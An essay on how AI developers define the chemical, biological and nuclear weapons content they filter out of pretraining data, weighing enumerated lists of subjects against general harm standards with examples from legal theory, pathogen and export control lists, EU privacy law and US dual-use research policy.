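# Lists or harm standards: how to define the hazardous content that is kept out of AI training data

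## What is filtered from training data, and the two ways to define it

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its development, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts text well. Developers assemble the text for this stage, called the pretraining corpus, from the public web, archives they reach through partnerships, text that people write for the purpose, and text that other models generate. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training text for that model runs to more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read that much, so a program has to find whatever the developer wants to leave out.

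Some training data could help a person do great harm. The recurring concern in developers' documents is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A developer who wants a model without such knowledge has to define which documents contain it. One way is to list forbidden subjects, as governments do for dangerous pathogens and sensitive exports. The other is to describe the kind of harm to avoid and judge every document against that description. Lawyers have long debated the same choice, which they call rules versus standards, and much of what they worked out applies here.

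### Why developers filter before training

The more familiar safeguard is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that serves its model over the internet can also screen what users send and what the model returns. Refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that further training typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more training can revive the capabilities it hides. Users get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to defeat them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even more exposed because an attacker can train the refusals away and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of such training, or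 fewer, consistently undo the existing protections.

Developers can also try to delete the knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, which reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain that they studied filtering instead because existing unlearning methods struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging other abilities.

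Filtering works at an earlier point. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the work by O'Brien and colleagues, explains the intuition in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*: a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the curation of training data in a first line of defence, which is to make the underlying model safer. It is only a first line because a model can still get the missing knowledge from a search tool while it works, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out.

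Filtering is also slow to get right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive and error-prone, with long waits for feedback. A developer who has removed too much doesn't have to start over, though. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could train dual-use material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while doing so would still be expensive for an adversary.

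### How a filter works, and how it errs

In the basic filtering procedure, a program scores each document in the corpus for harmfulness, and the developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. If the threshold is 0.9, a document that scores 0.95 is removed and one that scores 0.85 is kept.

Most of the difficulty is in the scoring. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of scorer. The one that needed the least compute was a string match, which scored each document by the density of names from a list connected with CBRN harm. A method that needed far more compute was to give a large language model a constitution, a written description of harmful and harmless content, and ask it to flag violations. Running the large model over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller model on labelled examples to sort harmful text from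 harmless text. A model that does this is called a classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents with a keyword blocklist, which takes less compute than a classifier but is less discerning. A language model had extracted the list's roughly 6,000 terms from a collection of biology papers. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with two or more blocked terms. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it scored as harmless.

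Any such filter removes some harmless documents (false positives) and lets some harmful ones through (false negatives). Lowering the threshold for removal reduces false negatives but increases false positives. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter so that less of the target material would get through.

Because hazardous text is rare, a filter with a low error rate can still remove many more harmless documents than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus of one million documents holds 1,000 harmful ones, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It removes 950 harmful documents and misses 50. It also removes 9,990 harmless ones, about ten for every harmful document it catches.

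Better scoring would reduce both errors, but it would not settle what to do with dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. Chen and colleagues give the example of general scientific ability, which could help an attacker but also helps many legitimate users. The developer has to decide which use matters more, and this is a bigger problem here than the filter misreading the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges that filtering is poorly suited to such cases, because what matters is how the model behaves towards its user rather than what it knows. It still considers filtering the safer option while the safeguards added after training are weak.

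A public test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so researchers measure the result of filtering by testing proxy knowledge, which is harmless but closely related to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data for proxy knowledge and tested for it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of roughly 1,200 expert-written questions on dual-use biology. A low score shows that a model lacks the proxy knowledge. It is reasonable to infer that the model is equally ignorant of the hazard itself, but the test doesn't measure that directly.

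### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content a court sets afterwards when it applies them. In Kaplow's example, a rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might prohibit releasing hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

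An enumerated list is a rule in this sense because it names the hazardous items or subjects in advance. A general harm standard states the kind of harm to avoid and requires judgement about each document. The string match that Chen and colleagues tried applies a list, while their constitution is closer to a standard.

Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree. A law with a partial list or stated criteria is more rule-like than a bare prohibition, but even a bare prohibition works much like a rule if everyone knows which government study the court will consult. By the same reasoning, a harm standard becomes something like a rule once a developer has trained a classifier on it and fixed the threshold, because anyone with a copy of the classifier could find out beforehand how it will treat a given document.

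Lists and harm standards also have different costs. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A developer writes the definition once and then applies it to hundreds of millions of documents.

The drawback of a list is that it fits its purpose imperfectly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that stands in for some purpose behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers some harmless cases, such as fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly. It is also under-inclusive because it misses some harmful ones, such as forty-year-olds who drive recklessly. A true rule binds even in these cases. If an official may set it aside whenever it fails to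 serve its purpose, it is only a rule of thumb. Schauer contrasts a police officer ordered to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour with one ordered to "ensure safe driving". The second officer is applying a standard and has much more discretion.

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers harmless documents, while a false positive is a harmless document that the filter actually removes. A program can apply a list perfectly and still remove harmless documents because the list covers them. With a harm standard, the errors come mostly from application, since the wording may capture exactly the right documents and the classifier may still misjudge them. Kaplow warns against assuming that standards are more precise merely because they allow every factor to count. Neither a court nor a small model filtering a web-sized corpus has unlimited time to weigh every factor.

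Schauer adds that making an exception to a rule is easier than extending it. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems a modest liberty, while using the sign to keep out bears and pigs looks like a larger claim of authority. The milder filter of O'Brien and colleagues has a similar imbalance, but for a procedural reason. Its classifier reviews only documents that contain blocked terms, so it can readmit harmless ones but can't catch hazardous documents that contain none of those terms.

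### What a harm standard might refer to

A standard needs a statement of the harm. Developers have borrowed the term "information hazard" from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom distinguishes a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous without the details. Data hazards are easier to list than idea hazards, because an author can express an idea without using any telltale name.

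Bostrom's definition is far too broad to use as a test for documents. His catalogue of harms includes having a film's ending spoiled and facing a rival job applicant who knows more. He also did not intend the definition to decide what to suppress, and he expressly leaves aside how the harms compare with the benefits of information. A developer who borrows the term still has to specify how serious the harm must be and how much a document must contribute to it.

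The older phrase "forbidden knowledge" partly overlaps with what is filtered from training data. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, use it for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. The literature they review recognises two main types: knowledge that researchers could obtain only by unacceptable means, and knowledge that would confer powers thought to belong to the divine. Filtering is narrower, since the knowledge already exists and people can still read it. They also observe that researchers who agree on the broad principle of what to forbid may still dispute whether a particular case falls under it, and this applies directly to filtering.

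### Two invented documents

Two invented documents illustrate the contrast. One is a public-health report that names a listed pathogen but teaches nothing dangerous. The other, the unlisted document, names no listed item but would add to a dangerous capability.

A developer who filters by the list wrongly removes the report (over-inclusion) and wrongly keeps the unlisted document (under-inclusion). Over-inclusion can be reduced by requiring two listed terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or by measuring how densely the terms occur, as Chen and colleagues did. A report that mentions the pathogen once in passing would then be kept, but one that is mainly about the pathogen would probably still be removed. Neither adjustment helps the filter catch the unlisted document.

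A general harm standard, applied well, keeps the report and removes the unlisted document. But it is hard to apply well. The report shares its vocabulary with dangerous texts, so a classifier that has learned to react to vocabulary will flag it. The unlisted document may look dangerous only to a specialist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context. A program that scores documents one at a time has little of that context. The list gives the wrong result for both documents, but two people who apply it will at least reach the same result.

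### What developers disclose

Several developers state that they filter their training data for safety, usually in a sentence or two. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company "filtered out certain harmful data" related to CBRN during pretraining. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. The GPT-4o system card had described filters against "harmful content or information hazards" and named child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN as the categories. That wording combines a harm standard with a short list of subjects, but it does not specify which texts about biology or chemistry should be removed.

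The 2026 documents for larger models give less detail about filtering. In the public summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but doesn't name a hazardous subject or say how much was removed. One passage on methods covers only illegal content, though much hazardous science is legal, and it lists keyword rules and classifiers only as measures that OpenAI's screening "may include". OpenAI is more specific about copyright, naming the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal for excluding websites. In the data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the only purpose of filtering that OpenAI mentions is to reduce personal information.

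Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has only half a sentence on this subject in more than 200 pages, which states that data cleaning and filtering included "deduplication and classification". Anthropic does not specify what the classification was meant to identify. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on filtering for safety, but it names only personal data and sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" material, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

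The blog post by Chen and colleagues is the main exception among the large companies' publications. They describe and compare their scorers and give the threshold they chose. But they wrote about experimental models, not a released version of Claude, and they did not publish their list of names or the share of documents removed.

Outsiders have tried to reconstruct the practice from such fragments. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering they described into eight strategies. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that the providers who reported filtering for safety did not describe their methods, how much data they removed or the effect on the model, which leaves outsiders little to check. It attributed the silence to commercial rivalry and fear of copyright suits. Neither motive has much to do with weapons, and *The 2026 Singapore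 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts shared filters for material such as bioweapon protocols as a mutual interest, on the grounds that no developer gains from having it in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues did release their filtering code, data and models. EleutherAI notes that they could be relatively open because the filter targets proxy knowledge, which is not dangerous in itself.

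## The case for enumerated lists

A published list of forbidden subjects would let outsiders work out most of what a developer has removed from its training data, which they cannot do if the developer reports only that it removed "harmful" data. Governments already keep such lists for dangerous pathogens and sensitive technology. The usual arguments for those lists also apply to training data, though some apply better than others.

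### What a list offers

People can plan around a rule if they can read beforehand what it covers. China's commerce ministry defended additions to its list of banned and restricted technology exports on this ground in October 2026, when a spokesperson described the new entries as precise and limited in scope, so that companies know where the boundary lies (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Kaplow makes the general point in his 1992 article that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily work out how it applies to something they are about to do than with a standard whose content is settled only afterwards.

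This argument doesn't fit training data perfectly, because most people who write web pages don't have a filter in mind, and giving them notice changes nothing. Notice matters more to the engineers who assemble the corpus and the archives that supply text for it. It also helps a biologist who wants to know, before choosing a model, whether the developer removed the literature on a particular virus. The biologist can look up the virus on a list, but under a harm standard would have to test the model or ask the developer.

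A list also makes it easier to treat like cases alike. In *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, Bernstein (2025) argues that the US Supreme Court relies on broad standards of its own making, which give judges so much discretion that the results are often inconsistent and unworkable, particularly in the lower courts. A developer who asks a team of contractors to label examples using a harm standard is in a similar position to the Court, since many other people then have to apply wording they did not write. For the same reason, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, ask for clear and narrow definitions in their own scheme for restricting pathogen data. A program that matches listed terms will give two documents with the same terms the same result, whoever runs it, although the documents may be alike only in their vocabulary.

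A list also limits scope, because anything not on it is allowed by default. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2025), explained when it last revised its export catalogue that companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and may export everything else freely provided they register the contract. Under a harm standard, any document might be harmful, so the developer has to judge them all. A filter built on fifty named subjects can still remove far too much within those subjects, but it won't cover a new field unless somebody adds an entry, which outsiders can see if the list is published. With a harm standard, a developer can make the filter remove more by lowering a classifier's threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, without changing the wording of the standard.

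Once it is in force, a list leaves the developer less discretion than a harm standard does. Removing biology papers may make a model worse at biology, so a company that sells the model has a reason to read "harmful" narrowly, while a company worried about bad publicity has a reason to read it broadly. The word supports either reading, much as Schauer's police officer with orders to "ensure safe driving" could justify stopping almost anyone or almost no one. The people who write the list still have plenty of discretion, but they use it once, at a known time, and they can take months over each entry and consult specialists, which a small classifier working through a web-sized corpus cannot do.

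### How the US government lists pathogens

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 is the basis for the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer the government restricts. The Secretary of Health and Human Services chooses the agents. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, the Secretary must consider the effects of exposure, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, and whether drugs and vaccines against it exist and work. The Secretary may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people, and must consult scientific experts and other federal departments. The Secretary must also review and republish the list every two years, or more often if needed, according to OpenJurist's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*.

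The list is in regulations from 2005, which the department has amended several times. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) gives the text as of August 2026. The list has 36 entries for agents that the health department regulates alone, including ricin and the smallpox virus, and eight for "overlap" agents that it regulates jointly with the Department of Agriculture, such as the anthrax bacterium. Thirteen of the 44 entries are in Tier 1, which carries extra requirements.

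An agent qualifies for listing if it has "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety" or, for the overlap agents, to animal health or animal products. This is a harm standard, but officials apply it to one agent at a time, with expert advice, and publish the names of the agents that meet it. A laboratory then needs to know only which agents it holds, without having to decide what counts as a severe threat.

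The entries can be quite specific. One defines a family of toxins by a pattern of amino acids. Another names Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, but a later exclusion exempts most of its subtypes. The regulations also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents, and genetic material that can produce infectious forms of the listed viruses, so a laboratory can't avoid the rules merely by altering a strain.

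Once an agent is listed, nobody may possess, use or transfer it without a certificate of registration. There are exemptions, for instance for diagnostic laboratories that find a listed agent in a patient's specimen and for approved medical products. An organisation that wants a certificate must appoint a Responsible Official, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment of that person and, for most private bodies, of the organisation and whoever controls it. The certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. Going by the section headings in the govinfo edition (2017), the other duties include biosafety, staff training, record-keeping, inspections and the reporting of thefts and losses, and violations can lead to civil fines.

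Because a listing places such a heavy burden on a laboratory, the regulations let a scientist who has weakened a strain apply in writing, with supporting evidence, to have it excluded. The department must reply in writing. If it refuses, the scientist can ask it to reconsider, and it then has to give its reasons. The department publishes the exclusions it grants, and an exclusion ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. A list makes these appeals fairly easy to run because both sides know which entry is in dispute.

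The list's criteria, such as contagiousness and the availability of vaccines, describe organisms and do not help determine whether a given text would help someone misuse them. The regulations do not restrict writing, keeping or posting the public-health report from the earlier example, which names a listed pathogen but teaches nothing dangerous. The report becomes a candidate for removal only when a developer turns the government's list into search terms. Much of the over-inclusion therefore comes from using the list for a purpose it was not designed to serve.

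Enumerated lists suit biological data better than prose. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two models trained on biological sequences with whole categories left out. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Unlike a web page, a genome in a database is usually labeled with the name of its organism, so a program can apply such a category with little guesswork.

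### How an export list describes a technology

Export controls look like a closer model, because they cover knowledge as well as objects. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to the commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026), 23 of them concern AI and fall under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Another five are biomedical, including some related to disease-causing microbes, and 12 concern solar power. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

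Most of the entries include specific technical indicators, according to the spokesperson quoted by 凤凰网. For example, one restricted entry covers engineering technology for polysilicon (the raw material of most solar cells) where a single production line can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. The entry uses a number where a standard might use a word like "advanced". An exporter whose line can make only 20,000 tonnes a year can therefore see that the entry doesn't apply, and two officials who look at the same line should reach the same answer.

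The AI entries that the spokesperson named are looser. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. Both entries describe what a technology does without giving a number, so people could disagree about borderline cases. A list offers less certainty where its entries are themselves standards.

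A list of technologies also needs a definition of export. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026), reporters from the state news agency Xinhua, asked which ways of offering an AI model abroad would count. The spokesperson replied that it mainly depended on whether restricted technology left China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's premises would count. Letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, nor would running a lightweight version on the user's own device. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the distinction could allow companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to keep expanding overseas.

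Even this regime leaves the government some discretion. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register certain transfers in advance. China's Ministry of Commerce names three kinds: selling ownership of a technology, licensing its use abroad, and letting control of its owner pass to a foreign party. A fourth item covers any other situation the ministry specifies by notice. Many countries' export laws go further, with catch-all controls that cover unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects a dangerous end use.

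### Why published information is exempt

The draft leaves out technology already in the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper. With narrow exceptions, US export law similarly exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

The reasons for the exemption are largely practical. A licence controls who receives a technology, so it achieves nothing once anybody can download it. US law exempts the research itself as well as published work, because otherwise a university might need a licence to discuss a result with a foreign colleague before publishing it. The Chinese ministry also says it wants to encourage international exchange in AI. New open-source releases of restricted AI technology would still count as exports, but 谢 and 黄 report that these would qualify for automatic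 licences, which the spokesperson described as release more or less on filing.

This exemption is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an export list as a filter, because it covers public text, which makes up most of a pretraining corpus. A developer who applied the Chinese draft with its exemption would remove almost nothing from a web crawl. The list might still matter for text that a developer gets privately, such as a company's internal engineering documents.

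A developer could keep the entries and drop the exemption, but the entries would then cover much more than their authors intended. The restricted entry on finding vulnerabilities with AI is tolerable as an export control partly because it exempts published literature. If used to filter public text, the same entry would exclude a large body of academic work that people use to defend software. Other entries have little to do with danger. AsiaOne describes the proposals as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. That may explain why solar technologies are listed, but a developer worried about mass casualties has no reason to remove a paper on solar panels.

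These two lists support the case for lists mainly as examples of method. They show that experts can turn a vague concern into entries that outsiders can read and apply, and that a government can maintain such a list for decades. A developer who wants a list for training data would have to write most of it from scratch, with entries designed for texts.

### The cost of writing and applying a definition

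Writing a good list takes a lot of work, and Kaplow explains when that work is worthwhile. Rules take more effort to write than standards but less to apply, so the choice depends heavily on how often people will have to apply the law. A standard is better for a situation that comes up once in ten years, because working out every detail in advance is mostly wasted effort. If a situation comes up millions of times, even a small saving on each decision will eventually outweigh the effort of drafting a rule.

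Some invented costs make this concrete. Suppose that a list costs 1,000,000 to write, because specialists have to agree on every entry, and 0.001 per document to apply. A harm standard costs only 100,000 to write but 0.01 per document to apply, because something has to read each document and judge it. For a corpus of *n* documents, the totals are:

- list: 1,000,000 + 0.001*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 0.01*n*

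The list costs 900,000 more than the harm standard at the start but 0.009 less per document, so the two break even at 100 million documents (900,000 ÷ 0.009). For a corpus of 400 million documents, the list costs 1.4 million in total and the standard costs 4.1 million.

On Kaplow's reasoning, frequent application favours lists. Filtering a corpus may be among the most extreme known cases, since it can mean applying one definition 400 million times, and courts rarely apply a single law that often.

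### Whether machine prediction changes the answer

The calculation assumes that judgement is expensive. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Casey and Niblett (2015) argue that technology will make that assumption false. They expect lawmakers to state a complex goal and machines to translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for each possible situation. They call these commands micro-directives, which they claim combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either.

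A classifier trained on a harm standard is close to what they had in mind. The developer describes the goal in general terms, and the classifier turns it into a decision about each document. Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier of this kind. If a classifier cuts the cost of applying the standard from 0.01 to 0.002 per document, the standard costs 0.9 million for 400 million documents. It is then less expensive than the list, which still costs 1.4 million.

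It wins at that size, at least. With the cheaper classifier, the list saves only 0.001 per document, which raises the break-even point from 100 million documents to 900 million. The largest corpora are probably bigger than that. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, another invented figure, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would hold ten billion documents.

| Documents | List, 0.001 each | Standard, 0.01 each | Standard, 0.002 each |
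|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 400 million | 1.4 million | 4.1 million | 0.9 million |
| 10 billion | 11 million | 100.1 million | 20.1 million |

At ten billion documents the list is cheaper again, by 9.1 million. The cost of writing the definition hardly matters at this scale, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the cost per document. Casey and Niblett's reply therefore succeeds on cost for the largest corpora only if running a classifier becomes almost as cheap as looking up words. There is still a gap between the two, since string matching took less compute than any classifier that Chen and colleagues tried.

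The difference of 9.1 million might be trivial next to the cost of training the model, and a developer might gladly pay it for a more accurate filter. The example includes only the cost of making decisions, not the consequences of wrong ones. It also assumes that a list is expensive to write, which may no longer be true now that a language model can compile one, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues. This saves a great deal of labour, but such a list hasn't been through the expert consultation that gives the select agent list much of its authority.

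Easier prediction might also weaken the argument from advance notice. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that people find standards hard to rely on because they can't be sure how a court will apply them, and that this drawback shrinks as computers get better at predicting the answer. For a training filter, the prediction could be exact, but only for people who have the classifier and its threshold. Most developers have not released their classifiers, so outsiders usually have only the wording of the standard to go on. They can use a list of subjects as soon as the developer publishes it, without any software.

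## The case for a general harm standard

A list is easy for outsiders to use because it sorts documents by subject, but subject is an unreliable guide to danger. Of two papers on the same virus, one might trace an outbreak through a city in the 1960s, while the other describes changes that made the virus spread more easily. A list of viruses treats both papers the same way, even though they enable a reader to do very different things. Developers remove hazardous text so that a model won't help people do certain things, so it seems sensible to define that text by what it would help them do.

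The other main argument is that nobody can name every hazard in advance. Hazardous content that a list omits stays in the corpus, and the omission may go unnoticed because no entry prompts anyone to look for it. A harm standard can cover a hazard that was unknown when the developer wrote it. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted this point when they banned toxic chemicals by intended purpose, whether or not the treaty's schedules name them.

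Bloomfield and colleagues drafted something close to a harm standard for biological training data. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels and define the four restricted levels by what an AI system could be expected to learn from the data. The lowest restricted level covers data from which a model would learn the general patterns of viral genomes and proteins. The highest covers data on what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known strains. All other biological data, which they expect to be the vast majority, would stay unrestricted. They give examples of data types for each level but describe these as preliminary.

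They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing the data quickly then greatly benefits public health. The outbreak changes the balance of harm and benefit, but not the pathogen or the data. Someone working from a list would have to delete the entry and later put it back.

Even so, Bloomfield and colleagues don't expect people to apply the levels directly. They want policymakers and scientists to write technical documents that turn the levels into "objective, readily applicable classifications", which seem much like a list.

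### How a privacy list grew by inference

Privacy lawyers have had a similar argument for years. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. The list in Article 9, as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, covers data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Nobody may process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

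A hospital record obviously belongs on this list, but data that reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly are harder to classify. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such data in August 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including details of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the authorities published the declarations online. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the case began when a person who had failed to file a declaration challenged the sanction.

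Article 9 of the GDPR doesn't list a partner's name as special-category data, but a reader who sees the name can often deduce something about the declarant's sex life or sexual orientation. The Court therefore treated publishing the name as processing special-category data, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*. An article on the legal news site Mondaq describes the resulting category as including data that become sensitive only through "deduction or cross-referencing".

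It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. In a later case the Court applied similar reasoning to customers' orders from an online pharmacy. According to another article on Mondaq, the judgment suggests that a shop selling halal food, religious garments or books by a prominent political author is now processing data about its customers' beliefs, if it can infer those beliefs from what they buy.

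Article 9 came to cover far more data, though its wording did not change. The Court extended it because a narrow reading would have left people exposed to the harm its list was meant to prevent. The Court did so even though, as Schauer observed, extending a rule looks like a larger claim of authority than making an exception to it.

### Solove's argument and the replies to it

The legal scholar Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, calls special legal protection for categories of sensitive data "a dead end". He finds the categories arbitrary, with no coherent theory behind them and boundaries too blurry to be useful. His main argument is that an organisation with enough data and a good learning algorithm can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary personal data. If the law also protects the data that support such inferences, nearly all personal data become sensitive and most organisations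 are already breaking the law. If it doesn't, anyone who wants a sensitive fact can use ordinary data as a proxy for it. Solove concludes that the law should protect data in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring them, whatever they are about.

The same dilemma arises with hazardous knowledge. A developer who applies a list strictly will keep documents that convey a hazard without naming it, but extending the list to everything from which a model could infer the hazard would remove much of chemistry and biology. The dilemma gets worse as models improve, because a better model can infer more from harmless text. A harm standard can avoid it because the developer judges a document by how much it adds to a dangerous capability, and a chemistry textbook usually adds very little. However, a thousand documents might each add too little to be removed and still add enough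 together to matter.

Defenders of lists can reply that the problem comes from extending the list to inferences. Sensitive categories roughly indicate where harm tends to occur, and legislators could confine them to data that state a sensitive fact outright. People would then be less protected against proxies, but organisations would know what the law required. *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported that the European Commission considered changing the definition of special categories in 2025 but dropped the idea from its final proposal. A more moderate reply is to keep the list for explicit cases and judge inferences by their risk. *Smart inference-driven risks* (2025) recommends such a test for Egypt, where the data protection law doesn't cover inferences.

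Solove's argument also creates a problem for using the harm standard as a filter. He holds that regulators can't determine anything meaningful from the data alone, because the harm depends on what people do with them. But a pretraining filter can only assess the data. When it scores a chemistry paper, nobody knows who will use the finished model or why. Followed to its conclusion, his reasoning supports controls on how people use a model more than it supports a better filter.

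Hazardous knowledge probably varies more than personal data in how much its content reveals about its likely use. A partner's name is harmless in most settings, but a detailed account of how to build a weapon has few innocent uses, so its content is good evidence of the harm it could do. Content is weaker evidence when a document has many legitimate uses, as most of the disputed documents do.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

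Any large web crawl picks up text about people's illnesses, beliefs and sex lives. A strict reading of Article 9, under which it also covers inferred information, would make it very difficult to train a language model lawfully on such a crawl. The Commission proposed a partial solution in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal would add an exception to Article 9 that allows special-category data to be processed to develop and operate AI systems, under strict conditions.

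The proposed wording, reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (2026), would first require a developer to take measures to keep special-category data out. If the developer still found such data in its training, testing or validation sets, or in the model, it would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to protect the data "without undue delay" from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

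The list of categories stays, but the developer's duty now depends on what it finds and how hard that would be to remove. In its explanation, the Commission accepts that some of the data will remain in training sets or in the model. Blocking outputs is a reasonable fallback for a stray medical detail in a model that a company serves online. It would be much less effective at restricting access to weapons knowledge in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the block.

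The proposal is not yet law. The member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's summary in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position allows special-category data in training sets only incidentally and as a residue, so a developer may not collect them on purpose. A developer that finds some must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The final negotiations can't start until it does (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A separate part of the package, which postpones deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has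 been in force since July 2026.

The governments' text also contains a provision much closer to a general standard. It would let developers process personal data for AI without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Cornelißen points out that developers must still weigh this interest against those of the people concerned, who keep a right to object. The campaign group noyb reads the provision as an automatic win for AI companies, with no material safeguards. The disagreement is partly about drafting, but it also reflects a general weakness of standards that require weighing interests, since the company does the weighing first and has a stake in the result.

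### US policy on dual-use research

The US government has moved from lists towards standards in deciding which biological experiments need special oversight. Its 2012 policy dealt with "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results somebody could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. A reviewer first checked whether a project involved any of 15 named agents and toxins, then whether it could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of seven types of effect, such as making an agent more harmful. The reviewer considered whether the project met the general definition only if both answers were yes.

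The policy therefore contained a harm standard, but applied it only to projects on the 15 listed agents. It did not cover projects on other pathogens, including coronaviruses, however dangerous those projects were.

In May 2024 the government published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. One category extended the list to every select agent and to other pathogens in the higher risk groups, and raised the number of experimental outcomes to nine. Another category applied to research that could be reasonably anticipated to create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. It had no closed list of pathogens, so a laboratory had to consider where its work might lead even if its starting material wasn't on any list.

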